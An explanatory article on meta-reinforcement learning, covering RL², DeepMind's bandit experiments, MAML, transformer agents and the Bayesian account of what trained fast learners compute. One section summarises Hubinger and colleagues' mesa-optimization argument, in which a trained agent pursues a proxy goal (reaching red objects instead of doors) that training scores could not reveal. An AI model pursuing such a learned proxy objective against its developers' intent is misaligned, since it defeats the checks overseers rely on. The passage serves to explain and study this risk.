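# Meta-reinforcement learning as a two-level model of evolution and lifetime learning

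## Two speeds of learning

Meta-reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system practises on many related tasks until it can learn a new one quickly. It involves two processes that run at different speeds. The slow process, outer training, adjusts a neural network over thousands or millions of tasks. The fast process runs inside the trained network, which improves at an unfamiliar task while working on it, without further adjustment from outside. Similarly, natural selection changes genomes over many generations, and the brains those genomes build learn within a single life. Researchers have therefore used these networks as a small model for studying what a learner ends up pursuing when a slower process with its own objective has shaped it.

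### Reinforcement learning and the two-armed bandit

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards. In the standard vocabulary, as set out in *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), an agent acts on an environment, which returns an observation that the agent uses to update an internal state. The agent's policy is the rule for choosing the next action based on that state. A reward is a number that scores an action in a given situation, and the aim is to find a policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

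The simplest case is the two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers, or arms. *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) uses a version in which each arm pays 1 with a fixed probability and otherwise pays 0. The agent has 100 pulls and does not know the probabilities. Suppose the left arm pays a quarter of the time and the right arm three quarters of the time. An agent that knew this would pull the right arm every time and win 75 on average, while one that chose by coin flip would average 50.

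A real agent has to learn which arm is better by pulling them, and some of those pulls will go to the worse arm. This is the conflict between exploration (trying an action to learn about it) and exploitation (taking the action that looks best so far). One pull of each arm gives only weak evidence. With these probabilities, the two results favour the better arm nine times in sixteen, are equal six times, and favour the worse arm once. An agent that commits to an arm after two pulls will sometimes choose the worse one for the remaining 98.

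Torsell and Barrett's *Learning How to Learn by Self-Tuning Reinforcement* describes two of the many ways to learn from results. In simple reinforcement, each action has a propensity, and the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to its propensity. It adds every payoff to the propensity of the action that earned it. If both arms start with a propensity of 1 and a win adds 1, a single win on the right raises the chance of pulling right from a half to two thirds, and a second win raises it to three quarters. In win-stay/lose-shift, the agent repeats an action that has just succeeded and drops one that has just failed.

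Neither rule is better on every machine. On the bandit above, win-stay/lose-shift earns only about 62 out of 100 on average, because it leaves the better arm after every unlucky pull. If one arm always paid and the other never did, win-stay/lose-shift would make at most one mistake, while simple reinforcement would keep making mistakes for a long time. A learner that knew what kind of machine it was likely to face could use the rule that suits that kind.

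### Weights and hidden state

A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers in it, the weights. A recurrent network applies the same formula at every time step and carries some of its internal activity forward from each step to the next. That activity is the hidden state, and it serves as the network's memory. In its plainest form the update is

h_t = f(W h_{t−1} + U x_t)

where x_t is the input at step t, h_t is the hidden state, W and U are the weights, and f is a fixed function that keeps the numbers within bounds. The network computes its choice of action from h_t.

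The behaviour of such a network can change in two ways. The first is training, in which an algorithm works out how a small change in each weight in W and U would affect the score, then adjusts all the weights to improve it. This usually takes a great deal of experience, and the effect lasts. The second is through the hidden state, which changes at every step even when the weights are fixed, and can lead to a different action. If the input includes the last action and the reward that followed it, the hidden state can hold something like a running tally of each arm's rewards, while the weights determine how the network keeps and uses the tally. Wang and colleagues froze the weights after training and reset the hidden state before every new bandit, so the network started a new tally each time but kept the same method of tallying.

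The fast learner, or in-context learner, is the trained network with its weights frozen, which adapts only through its hidden state. The task distribution is the range of tasks used in outer training and how often each one appears. A lifetime is all of the network's interaction with one task, during which it keeps its memory. The outer objective is the quantity that outer training increases, which here is total reward per lifetime.

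Outer training uses reward to adjust the network's weights, and the network also receives the same reward values as an input, its reward signal. After training, the network still receives this input, but reward no longer adjusts its weights.

### Evolution as the slow process

In the analogy's simplest form, natural selection corresponds to outer training, the genome to the weights, and what a brain learns during its lifetime to the hidden state. Children are born with brains that can learn a language in a few years, but the language itself is not passed on in the genes. Each new life starts with roughly the same inherited equipment, just as the network starts each new bandit with the same weights and an empty memory. The match is rough, if only because a genome is far too small to list the connections of a brain.

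Fitness takes the place of the outer objective, and "number of offspring" is too crude a measure of it. Biologists commonly use inclusive fitness, which W. D. Hamilton defined in 1964. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) describes it as an individual's influence on the transmission of its genes, through its own reproduction and that of its genetic relatives. To calculate it, biologists start with the individual's own offspring, remove the part due to the particular help or harm it received from its neighbours, and add its effects on the reproduction of others, weighted by relatedness (one half for a full sibling, one eighth for a cousin). The removal keeps any offspring from being counted twice. Hamilton's rule follows, which says that selection favours a costly act of help when rb > c, where c is the cost to the helper, b the benefit to the recipient and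 r their relatedness. Selection therefore favours giving up one offspring so that a full sister can raise three more, since half of three exceeds one. Critics object that inclusive fitness requires an organism's reproductive success to be a sum of separate contributions, each due to one actor. *The inclusive fitness controversy* (Birch, 2017) accepts this point but argues that the condition roughly holds when selection is weak. Wild and West reject a recent proposal to replace the concept, which they trace to a misunderstanding of Hamilton's definition. They also say that selection leads organisms to look *as if* they were designed to maximize fitness, and that this is an approximation. Selection can favour a bird that feeds its sister's chicks even if the bird has no notion of relatedness.

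### Learning to learn, from monkeys to networks

The idea that learning can itself improve with practice is older than the networks. In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow gave eight rhesus monkeys a series of 344 puzzles. According to Torsell and Barrett, each puzzle used a new pair of objects, such as a handkerchief and a small pillow. The monkeys had a number of trials with each pair, and the same object always covered a piece of food. Harlow randomly varied which object was on the left and which was on the right, so the monkeys couldn't use position to find the food.

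A monkey could only guess on the first trial of each problem, so its accuracy on the second trial shows how well it learned from the first. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reports that second-trial accuracy rose from 52% over the first 8 problems, hardly better than chance, to more than 90% over the last 112. Nothing about the objects in one problem could have helped with later objects. The monkeys had become better at learning this kind of problem, and Harlow called the result a learning set. *Learning set formation and conceptualization* (Thomas, 2012) quotes his description of it as "learning how to learn efficiently in the situations the animal frequently encounters".

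In Torsell and Barrett's view, the monkeys moved from something like simple reinforcement to something like win-stay/lose-shift, applied to objects rather than positions. Their model shows that ordinary reinforcement could produce this change if it acts on the tendencies to stay and to shift. Medin also preferred a modest explanation, in which the monkeys carried expectations of reward from one problem to the next without complex abstraction. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that the monkeys improved than it is for any particular mechanism.

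The choice of practice problems also mattered. Medin reports that monkeys given 2,000 trials on just six pairs of objects did no better on new problems than untrained monkeys. In another experiment four objects were enough, but the experimenter kept recombining them, so an object that was right in one problem could be wrong in the next. Harlow's experiment shows slow learning improving fast learning, but both took place within each monkey's lifetime, so evolution was not the slow process.

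Jürgen Schmidhuber applied the idea to computing, with evolution as an explicit model, in a 1987 diploma thesis in Munich. In the abstract, reproduced in the GP Bibliography, he proposed that a learning system should treat every problem as at least two problems: solving it, and improving the strategies it uses to solve it. The second problem could be split the same way, and so on through further levels, with some "evolutionary pressure" to keep the changes useful. Schmidhuber (2017) later summarized the design as genetic programming, a method that breeds computer programs by variation and selection, applied to itself. He conceded in the thesis abstract that available computers were far too weak for the purpose and that the results contained no concrete case of self-reference.

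In 2001, Sepp Hochreiter, Steven Younger and Peter Conwell gave a working demonstration with a recurrent network. As Wang and colleagues describe the method, the network had to predict the output of an unknown function that changed from one training episode to the next. At each step it received a new input and the correct answer for the previous step. Memorizing any single function was useless, so training favored using the recent answers to identify the current function. After training, the network could improve its predictions on new functions with its weights held constant.

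In a companion paper, *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001) tried several recurrent designs. The only one that fully succeeded was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), whose memory cells have gates that control what enters and leaves. One family of tasks consisted of the sixteen Boolean functions of two inputs, such as AND and OR. Whenever the function changed, the network's error jumped, then fell again within about ten examples. The researchers found a four-unit binary code in the memory cells, enough to give each of the sixteen functions its own label.

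That is a limited kind of learning, since the network had almost certainly been trained on all sixteen functions and only had to identify which one it was given. The quadratic functions were a harder test. Their six coefficients could take any value between −1 and 1, so a new function was very unlikely to match one from training, yet the network still learned each in roughly 30 to 35 examples.

Hochreiter's network received the right answer one step late. An agent in a bandit task never receives the right answer and sees only the reward for its own choice. In 2016, Wang and colleagues replaced the delayed answer with the agent's last action and its reward, and an algorithm named RL² independently did the same. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) counts RL² as the first landmark among learners that adapt through memory and traces a line from it to much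 larger agents.

### What does the fast learner pursue?

An agent that learns to act from rewards, rather than to give correct answers, may be pursuing something, which raises a question that hardly arose for the function-learning network. If a slow process selects for one quantity and produces a fast learner, what does the fast learner pursue when conditions change? It could pursue that quantity, or something that was only correlated with it in the conditions where selection took place.

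*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) applies this question to trained AI. The paper calls a system an optimizer if the system searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer in this sense (*mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*, below instead of above). The definition depends on what happens inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

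Hubinger and colleagues use humans as an illustration. To a first approximation, evolution selected for inclusive fitness, and it produced brains that plan toward goals of their own. People mostly do not care how common their genes are, and some decide to have no children. The researchers say in a footnote that they do not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny. They offer it as an evocative comparison and, to some extent, as proof that selection can produce planners whose goals differ from what was selected for.

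Hubinger and colleagues' worry about AI rests on a simpler point. Once training is over, the training objective no longer influences what the model does. If the model is a mesa-optimizer, its behaviour follows from whatever objective it acquired, and training guarantees at most that this objective led to good scores on the training tasks. Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in the training mazes is red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, so a developer cannot tell from the scores which objective the agent has learned. Suppose the agent then faces a distribution shift, a change between the tasks in training and the tasks afterwards, and the new mazes have blue doors and scattered red objects. The agent may head for the door, it may get lost, or it may navigate as skilfully as before to a red object. The last possibility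 is the one that concerns Hubinger and colleagues. A developer who had checked only the agent's training performance would have had no warning, and a more capable system could do more in pursuit of the wrong objective.

A fast learner is not necessarily a mesa-optimizer. A network whose hidden state only implemented win-stay/lose-shift would adapt to each new bandit without comparing plans. Hubinger and colleagues cite RL² as evidence that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms, but whether a particular network has learned one depends on its internal workings, which are hard to interpret. Researchers can more easily test which goal an agent pursues from its behavior, by changing the tasks so that the candidate goals require different behavior and recording which goal the agent still reaches.

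## How slow training produces a fast learner

In 2016, a standard deep reinforcement learning program needed tens of thousands of episodes, or nearly 40 days of continuous play, to master one Atari game, while a human player needed two hours. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) attributed the difference largely to prior knowledge, which the program had to build from scratch for every game. They used an ordinary, slow reinforcement learning algorithm to train a recurrent network that would itself learn quickly. The name RL² refers to one reinforcement learning process producing another.

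### One lifetime, step by step

The tasks in RL² are Markov decision processes, which are decision problems defined by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to an end. A lifetime here is several episodes of the same task.

A lifetime begins with a task drawn at random from the task distribution and an empty hidden state. At each step the network receives the current state (or an observation, if it can see only part of the state), its last action, the reward that followed, and a termination flag, which is 1 if an episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. The network combines this input with its hidden state to produce a new hidden state and a probability for every available action. The program then samples the next action from those probabilities.

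When an episode ends, the environment resets to a starting state, but the agent's hidden state carries over. The agent therefore begins its second attempt at a maze with whatever it stored during the first. The termination flag lets it distinguish a reset from an effect of its last action.

The weights stay fixed during each lifetime. After a large batch of lifetimes, the outer algorithm adjusts them so that actions which led to more reward than expected become more likely. Duan and colleagues used trust region policy optimization, an algorithm that limits how far one update can change the agent's behaviour. Outer training took up to 1,000 updates for bandits and up to 10,000 for harder decision problems. In outline:

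```
start with random weights θ
repeat for many updates:
    repeat for many lifetimes:
        draw a task M from the task distribution
        clear the hidden state h
        for each of n episodes:
            put M into a starting state
            until the episode ends:
                h, action ← network(θ, h, observation,
                                    last action, last reward, flag)
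                carry out the action in M and record the reward
    adjust θ to raise the average total reward per lifetime
```

After outer training, the agent meets new tasks in the same way, but the last line no longer runs.

Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein (2023), in *RL³*, write the outer objective in essentially this form:

J(θ) = E_M [ Σ_{t=0}^{H} γ^t R_M(s_t, a_t) ]

θ stands for the weights, M for a task from the task distribution, H for the last step of the lifetime, and R_M(s_t, a_t) for the reward in M for taking action a_t in state s_t. E_M is the average over tasks and over chance events within them. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Duan and colleagues used γ = 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

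Since J is an average over tasks, memorizing one task doesn't help the agent, just as it didn't help Hochreiter's network. If different tasks require different actions, the agent can score well only by working out which task it faces, and its only evidence is the history of states, actions and rewards. Outer training therefore favours weights that make the hidden state a useful record of that history and use the record to choose better actions. Nobody specifies what the record should contain or how the agent should explore.

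### Why exploration pays over a lifetime

The sum in the formula runs across episode boundaries to the end of the lifetime, so an action can be worthwhile for what the agent learns from it. Wang and colleagues built a bandit that shows this. It has eleven arms and allows five pulls. One of the first ten arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1, and the position of the good arm changes between lifetimes. The eleventh arm pays only a tenth of the good arm's number, so a payout of 0.2 means that arm 2 is the good one.

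With a single pull, the eleventh arm is the worst choice. Its average reward is 0.55, while a random choice among the others averages 1.4. Over five pulls, it is better to start with the eleventh arm. An agent that does so and then goes straight to the good arm earns 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55 on average. An agent that tries the other arms one by one, and stays with the good arm if it finds it, averages only 11. The trained network learned the better strategy, pulling the eleventh arm once and then the good arm four times.

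This training included no bonus for gathering information. Outer training favoured a first pull that gave up immediate reward only because it increased the reward from the next four pulls. The network makes that first pull before it has any evidence about the machine, so with its weights frozen it would make the same first pull on any eleven-armed bandit, even one whose eleventh arm provided no information.

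The same reasoning explains why the hidden state has to carry over from one episode to the next. If outer training scored each attempt at a maze separately and cleared the memory in between, the agent would get no reward for remembering the exit after reaching it. The lifetime objective rewards remembering the exit because doing so shortens every later attempt.

### How good is the learned algorithm?

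Bandits make a good first test because mathematicians have already worked out strong algorithms for them. Duan and colleagues drew each arm's chance of paying 1 uniformly between 0 and 1, and tried every combination of 5, 10 or 50 arms with 10, 100 or 500 pulls. They averaged the total reward over 1,000 machines and compared RL² with several algorithms that people had designed:

- The Gittins index gives each arm a score that combines its record so far with the value of what another pull could reveal. Always choosing the arm with the highest index is Bayes-optimal (it earns the most expected reward given the prior and the observations so far) when play continues indefinitely and later rewards count for less.
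- Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's payoff rate, draws one value at random from each distribution, and pulls the arm with the highest draw.
- UCB1 adds a bonus to each arm's average payoff, and the bonus is larger for arms with few pulls.

| Arms | Pulls | Random choice | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
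| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With 10 arms and 100 pulls, an agent that knew the best arm from the start would earn about 91 on average. RL² earned 83.5, which was 0.7 more than the Gittins index. That lead is too small to be strong evidence that RL² is better. When Mishra, Rohaninejad and colleagues (2017) ran the same test with a different network in *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner*, their 95% confidence interval was plus or minus 0.8. A learned algorithm could still beat the Gittins index on a short task, because the index is optimal for indefinite play. An agent with exactly 100 pulls should stop exploring sooner, and outer training on 100-pull lifetimes can teach it when to stop.

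With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² earned 438.9, well behind the Gittins index at 463.7. Either the network could not carry out a better algorithm, or outer training had failed to find one. To find out which, Duan and colleagues recorded the choices of the Gittins index on many machines and trained a network of the same design to imitate them by supervised learning, in which the network receives the correct choice at every step. The imitator matched the Gittins index on test machines, so the network could run the better algorithm, but the outer reinforcement learning had failed to find it. Hoppmann and Scholz support this explanation in a survey, where they report that RL² performs better with proximal policy optimization, a more recent outer algorithm.

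The discount factor may have contributed, although the imitation experiment does not test this. At 0.99 per step, a reward 400 pulls later has less than 2% of the weight of an immediate one, so outer training gave little credit for information whose benefits lasted that long. Whatever the cause, the gap shows that the kind of learner that emerges depends on how well the slow process searches as well as on the outer objective.

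### Longer problems and mazes

In a bandit, an action affects the agent's reward and knowledge but does not change the machine. Duan and colleagues next used random decision problems in which actions also move the agent between states. Each problem had ten states and five actions, with randomly drawn rewards and transition probabilities, and each episode lasted ten steps. The table compares RL² with the best of the designed algorithms for each lifetime length.

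| Episodes per lifetime | Best designed algorithm | RL² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150.2 | 156.2 |
| 25 | 427.8 | 445.7 |
| 50 | 930.7 | 936.1 |
| 75 | 1449.2 | 1428.8 |
| 100 | 1973.9 | 1913.7 |

RL²'s early lead may come from having trained on lifetimes of the right length, which taught it to exploit sooner. Ten episodes give the agent 100 observations for 50 combinations of state and action, or about two each. That is far too few to learn the whole problem, so an agent does better to settle early on something that looks good. The designed algorithms mostly aim at good long-run performance and keep exploring for longer.

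Duan and colleagues again blamed the reversal on outer training, which becomes harder as lifetimes lengthen. Bhatia and colleagues later found evidence that how the network handles its history is also a problem. They rebuilt RL² with a newer outer algorithm and a transformer, a type of network with better access to distant parts of its history. On the same kind of random problem, this version still earned a smaller share of the achievable reward as lifetimes became very long. They then gave the network a running estimate of each action's value as an additional input, computed afresh for each task by a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm. With this summary of its experience, the agent kept improving as lifetimes lengthened.

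The third test used mazes that the agent saw only through first-person images. The agent had two episodes of up to 250 steps in each maze, with the same layout and target in both. It earned 1 for reaching the target and lost 0.04 at every step, with a tiny penalty for hitting a wall. Duan and colleagues trained it on 1,000 small mazes and tested it on 1,000 others. When it reached the target, it took an average of 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. In 91.7% of the mazes, the second path was no longer than the first.

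Since the weights were frozen, the improvement between episodes had to come from the hidden state. The agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched the maze again. It also gained nothing from further practice. When it was given five episodes, the third, fourth and fifth took between 42 and 44 steps. Outer training had rewarded it only for lifetimes of two episodes. In larger mazes, with more time per episode, the average fell from 180.1 steps in the first episode to 151.8 in the second, and the share of mazes with a second path no longer than the first dropped to 71.4%. These figures come from the best training run, and performance varied greatly with the random starting weights.

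### Taking away the reward input

Wang and colleagues at DeepMind independently developed almost the same design. In their two-armed bandit experiment, a network with only 48 memory units practised on 20,000 machines and was then tested on 300 new ones. It did better than Thompson sampling and UCB, and somewhat worse than the Gittins index. The reported curve averages the five best of 100 training configurations, so it shows what the method can achieve more than what a typical run would produce.

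The two groups differed mainly in their choice of tasks. Duan and colleagues mostly used problems with little structure to exploit, such as bandits with independent arms. Wang and colleagues were more interested in tasks with a hidden regularity, like the bandit with an informative arm.

Removing only the reward input reduced performance to chance. The same happened on an easier bandit, where one arm gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and on a two-stage decision task from neuroscience.

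The researchers acknowledged that this outcome was predictable. Without the reward input, the bandit network received only its previous choice and the number of the current pull, and neither indicates which arm is better on this machine. Across many machines each arm is the better one equally often, so any pattern of pulls that ignores the results earns the same on average as guessing. The test is useful because it separates the two roles of reward. Reward still adjusted the weights during outer training, but the network also needs it as information to learn within a lifetime. This doesn't establish that the network pursues reward, because a network could treat a payout simply as a clue about which arm to pull.

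Wang and colleagues also turned Harlow's monkey experiment into a task for a network. The agent saw two unfamiliar pictures on a simulated screen and chose one by turning its view towards it. One picture gave a reward of 1 and the other a penalty of 1, and the same pair returned for up to ten rounds, swapping sides at random. On pictures it had never seen in training, the agent chose correctly from the second round onwards, whichever picture it had tried first. However, even with the best settings, only 43% of outer training runs reached top performance with a two-layer memory, and 26% with a single layer.

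### Adapting by changing the weights

Meta-reinforcement learning does not have to keep the weights frozen in a new task. In *model-agnostic meta-learning*, or MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced, the agent learns a new task by gradient descent, adjusting its weights in small steps as in ordinary training. Outer training looks for starting weights from which one or a few such steps go a long way. If L_M(θ) is the error on task M (in reinforcement learning, expected reward with a minus sign), the adapted weights after one step are

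θ′ = θ − α∇L_M(θ)

where ∇L_M(θ) is the direction in which the error rises fastest and α is the size of the step. Outer training adjusts the starting weights θ to reduce the error at θ′, after the step. A person has thus chosen the learning rule in advance, and outer training supplies only a good place to start. In RL², outer training has to find the learning rule as well. In the evolutionary analogy, MAML resembles inheriting a well-prepared brain together with a fixed rule for changing it.

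A MAML agent can keep taking gradient steps for as long as new experience arrives, and Finn and colleagues found that their simulated robots continued to improve after the first step. But each gradient step used 20 or 40 attempts of 200 time steps. When Mishra and colleagues compared the methods on the same robots, the networks with memory worked out the required speed or direction within moments of starting their first attempt. On the bandit with 10 arms and 100 pulls, MAML earned 70.1 and the recurrent network earned 83.5. A network with memory can learn shortcuts that suit its particular family of tasks, whereas gradient descent is a general-purpose rule.

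### From recurrent networks to transformers

A recurrent network compresses its whole past into one hidden state and rewrites that state at every step, so early information is easily lost. A network with attention keeps a record of many past steps and, for each new decision, calculates how much each of them should count. It can then retrieve a reward from 200 steps ago directly. Transformers are networks built mainly from attention. Their weights can stay frozen during a task, like those of a recurrent network, with the stored record serving as memory in place of the hidden state.

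Mishra and colleagues combined attention with layers that merge information from neighbouring time steps. On a bandit with 50 arms and 1,000 pulls, their network scored 889.8, compared with 847.4 for a recurrent network and 944.1 for the Gittins index. In the small mazes, its average path fell from 50.3 steps in the first episode to 34.8 in the second. Better memory therefore helped, but on the bandit it closed less than half of the gap between the recurrent network and the Gittins index.

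*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023), from DeepMind, was the largest early demonstration. It trained a transformer in a simulated 3D world with more than 10^40 possible tasks. Many tasks had hidden rules that the agent had to discover by experiment, such as two particular objects turning into a third when they touch. In training, the agent had up to six attempts at each task and kept its memory between attempts. The transformer improved within a few minutes on tasks it had never met, at a pace comparable to that of human players, while a plain recurrent network failed to adapt. An automatic curriculum kept changing the task distribution by selecting tasks at the edge of the agent's current ability, because most random tasks were too easy or too hard to teach it anything.

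More recently, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied the recipe to language models, which are transformers already trained on vast amounts of text. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, they trained an open model on five games, including Minesweeper and Wordle. A lifetime was three attempts at the same puzzle, and the model could read the full text of its earlier attempts. The outer objective was the number of successful attempts. They then froze the weights and tested the model on two games it had not trained on, a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind. A version with 14 billion weights matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the method clearly beat standard reinforcement learning on separate attempts. Three attempts was the practical limit because a longer history would have exceeded the amount of text the model could read at once.

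Other projects with language models change how much each attempt counts. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) adds a separate discount between episodes, which sets how much credit an early action gets for success in later attempts. *MAGE* (2026) trains agents over several rounds against the same opponent and bases the training signal on the reward in the final round. An agent trained this way is not penalized for losing early rounds if it learns something from them, whereas in RL² every loss during exploration lowers the total reward, and later rewards have to make up the difference.

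## What the fast learner computes

The outer algorithm in RL² raises the network's average total reward over the task distribution. A Bayesian decision-maker whose prior matched that distribution would maximize the same quantity, though the algorithm itself contains no probability theory. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) builds a general account of meta-learning on this equivalence. Each batch of lifetimes is a random sample from the prior, so its average reward estimates the Bayesian score. A network that reached the highest possible score would be Bayes-optimal, whatever its internal computations.

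A coin-tossing task shows where the inference comes from. Suppose a network predicts the tosses of a coin, and each lifetime uses a new coin whose chance of heads is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Coins that favour heads are more likely to land heads on the first toss, so most lifetimes that open with heads involve such coins. In those lifetimes, the second toss is heads two times in three. A network that learns to match these frequencies will therefore predict 2/3 after one head, as Bayes's rule does. Nobody has to calculate this for the network, because the sampling of coins already weights the training data correctly. Ortega and colleagues say that training "amortizes" the inference, meaning that most of the computation is done during training and the network afterwards only has to map the history of tosses to a prediction.

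This argument concerns the best possible policy. It applies to a real network only as far as the network can represent that policy and outer training can find it. On bandit problems with 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² fell well short of that policy.

### Making the belief part of the state

A belief is a probability for every task in the distribution, given everything the agent has seen. After each step the agent can update it by Bayes's rule:

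b_{t+1}(M) ∝ b_t(M) × P(r_{t+1}, s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t, M)

Here b_t(M) is the probability of task M after t steps, and the last factor is the probability that M would have produced the reward and state that followed the agent's action. The update shifts probability toward the tasks that made this outcome more likely.

*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) explains how the belief turns learning into an ordinary decision problem. The agent doesn't know the rules of its task, but it knows how each possible outcome would change its belief, and it can calculate each outcome's probability by averaging over tasks. Combining the environment's state and the belief into one larger state, the hyper-state, therefore gives a decision problem with no unknown rules. This is called the Bayes-adaptive decision problem, and its best policy is the Bayes-optimal one.

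For a bandit with k pulls left, the value of pulling arm a with belief b is

Q_k(b, a) = Σ_r P(r | b, a) [ r + max_{a′} Q_{k−1}(b′, a′) ]

where b′ is the belief after reward r, and Q_0 is zero. (This version leaves out discounting.) The value of information enters through b′, and information that could not change a later choice adds nothing.

Zintgraf and colleagues compare two agents in a small grid where the goal could be in any of several cells. At first the belief gives each of these cells the same probability, and a cell's probability drops to zero once the agent has visited it and found nothing. The Bayes-optimal agent sweeps through the remaining cells in an efficient order. An agent that uses posterior sampling, the general form of Thompson sampling, picks one possible cell at random, walks straight to it, and then picks another, often crossing cells it has already ruled out. From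 its second episode onwards, the Bayes-optimal agent performs as well as an agent that knows where the goal is, whereas posterior sampling needs six episodes to do so.

Solving the Bayes-adaptive problem exactly is rarely possible. Over 100 pulls, a two-armed bandit has about 4.6 million possible tallies of wins and losses, and a ten-armed bandit has more than 10²². The Gittins index avoids considering every combined tally by scoring each arm separately, but that works only if the arms are independent. Outer training adjusts a policy directly instead of working through the tree of possible beliefs.

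### One win, two priors

The prior affects more than the speed of learning. For example, suppose two learners are each Bayes-optimal for the machines they were trained on. The first was trained on independent machines, where each arm's chance of paying is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The second was trained on linked machines, where the two arms' chances sum to 1 and the left arm's chance is 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability.

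Both learners pull the left arm and win. On an independent machine, the estimate for an arm is (wins + 1)/(pulls + 2), which gives 2/3 for the left arm and leaves the right arm at 1/2. On a linked machine, a win on the left arm is three times as likely if that arm is the good one, so the probability that it is the good one rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The estimate for the left arm is then 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625, and the estimate for the right arm falls to 0.375, although the learner has not pulled it.

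| Results on the left arm | Independent: left | Independent: right | Linked: left | Linked: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One win | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| One win, one loss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two wins | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ten wins | 0.917 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

After one win and one loss on the left arm, all the estimates are equal again, but the learners should still act differently. Suppose two pulls remain. On the independent machine, pulling the right arm next gives 1/2 + (1/2 × 2/3) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 1.083 expected wins, while pulling the left arm again gives 1.05. The right arm is better because it is untested, so one result changes its estimate more. On the linked machine either choice gives 1.125 expected wins, because a loss on one arm is as informative as a win on the other.

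The learners also differ in what they have to remember. The independent learner has to keep four counts, the wins and losses on each arm. The linked learner needs only one number, which goes up by one after a win on the left arm or a loss on the right, and down by one after a loss on the left or a win on the right. It pulls the left arm when the number is positive and the right arm when it is negative.

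Summaries like these are called sufficient statistics, because they contain everything in the history that matters for the decision. *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) shows that, in general, the best possible learner can choose using only the current state and its belief about the task. A recurrent network receives the history one step at a time, so its hidden state can carry this belief if the weights perform the right update. In RL², any such belief is implicit. Zintgraf and colleagues made it explicit by training one part of the network to output a belief from which another part could predict rewards and states, including future ones. In their grid, this agent performed as well as the fully informed one from its third episode onward.

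Wang and colleagues trained some networks on machines with linked arms and others on machines with independent arms, then tested each group on the other kind. Each group did worse than the networks trained on that kind, so the two sets of weights contained different learning rules, as the theory predicts.

Other experiments used linked machines with payoff rates of 0.1 and 0.9 (easy), 0.4 and 0.6 (hard), or any pair that sums to 1. The one-number policy is optimal for all of these, so a network that learned it perfectly on one set would also play the others optimally. Networks trained on the 0.25/0.75 machines came close to this. On the hard machines, they did as well as networks trained there, or slightly better. Networks trained on the hard machines did relatively poorly on the rest. Since the optimal policy was the same, the shortfall must come from what outer training found. Perhaps the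 networks learned the policy badly from the noisy rewards, or learned it only for the small tallies that are common on hard machines.

A belief can also be about how quickly a task changes. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, the payoff rates shifted during the lifetime, quickly on some machines and slowly on others, and the network had only its rewards to tell the two kinds apart. When the researchers fitted a simple learning model to its choices, the estimated learning rate was higher on the fast-changing machines. This makes sense because old results go out of date sooner on those machines.

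### Comparing trained networks with the Bayesian solution

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on fourteen tasks for which they could compute the exact answer. Ten were prediction tasks, such as the coin, and four were two-armed bandits, all with lifetimes of 20 steps. The team trained ten recurrent networks on each task and compared them with the Bayes-optimal agent. They measured the difference in predicted probabilities on the prediction tasks, and the difference in reward on the bandits because several policies can be equally good there.

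The trained networks behaved in a way that was almost indistinguishable from the optimum. The ten networks differed early in training but then converged on the same behaviour, which suggests that training reliably leads to it.

Mikulik and colleagues also asked whether the networks reached these answers by an internal process similar to the Bayes-optimal agent's. They treated each agent as a machine that moves from one state to another as inputs arrive. One machine simulates another if a translation between their states preserves both the moves and the outputs. They fed the same history to a network and to the Bayes-optimal agent, trained a second network to translate one's states into the other's, and checked what the receiving agent did from the translated state.

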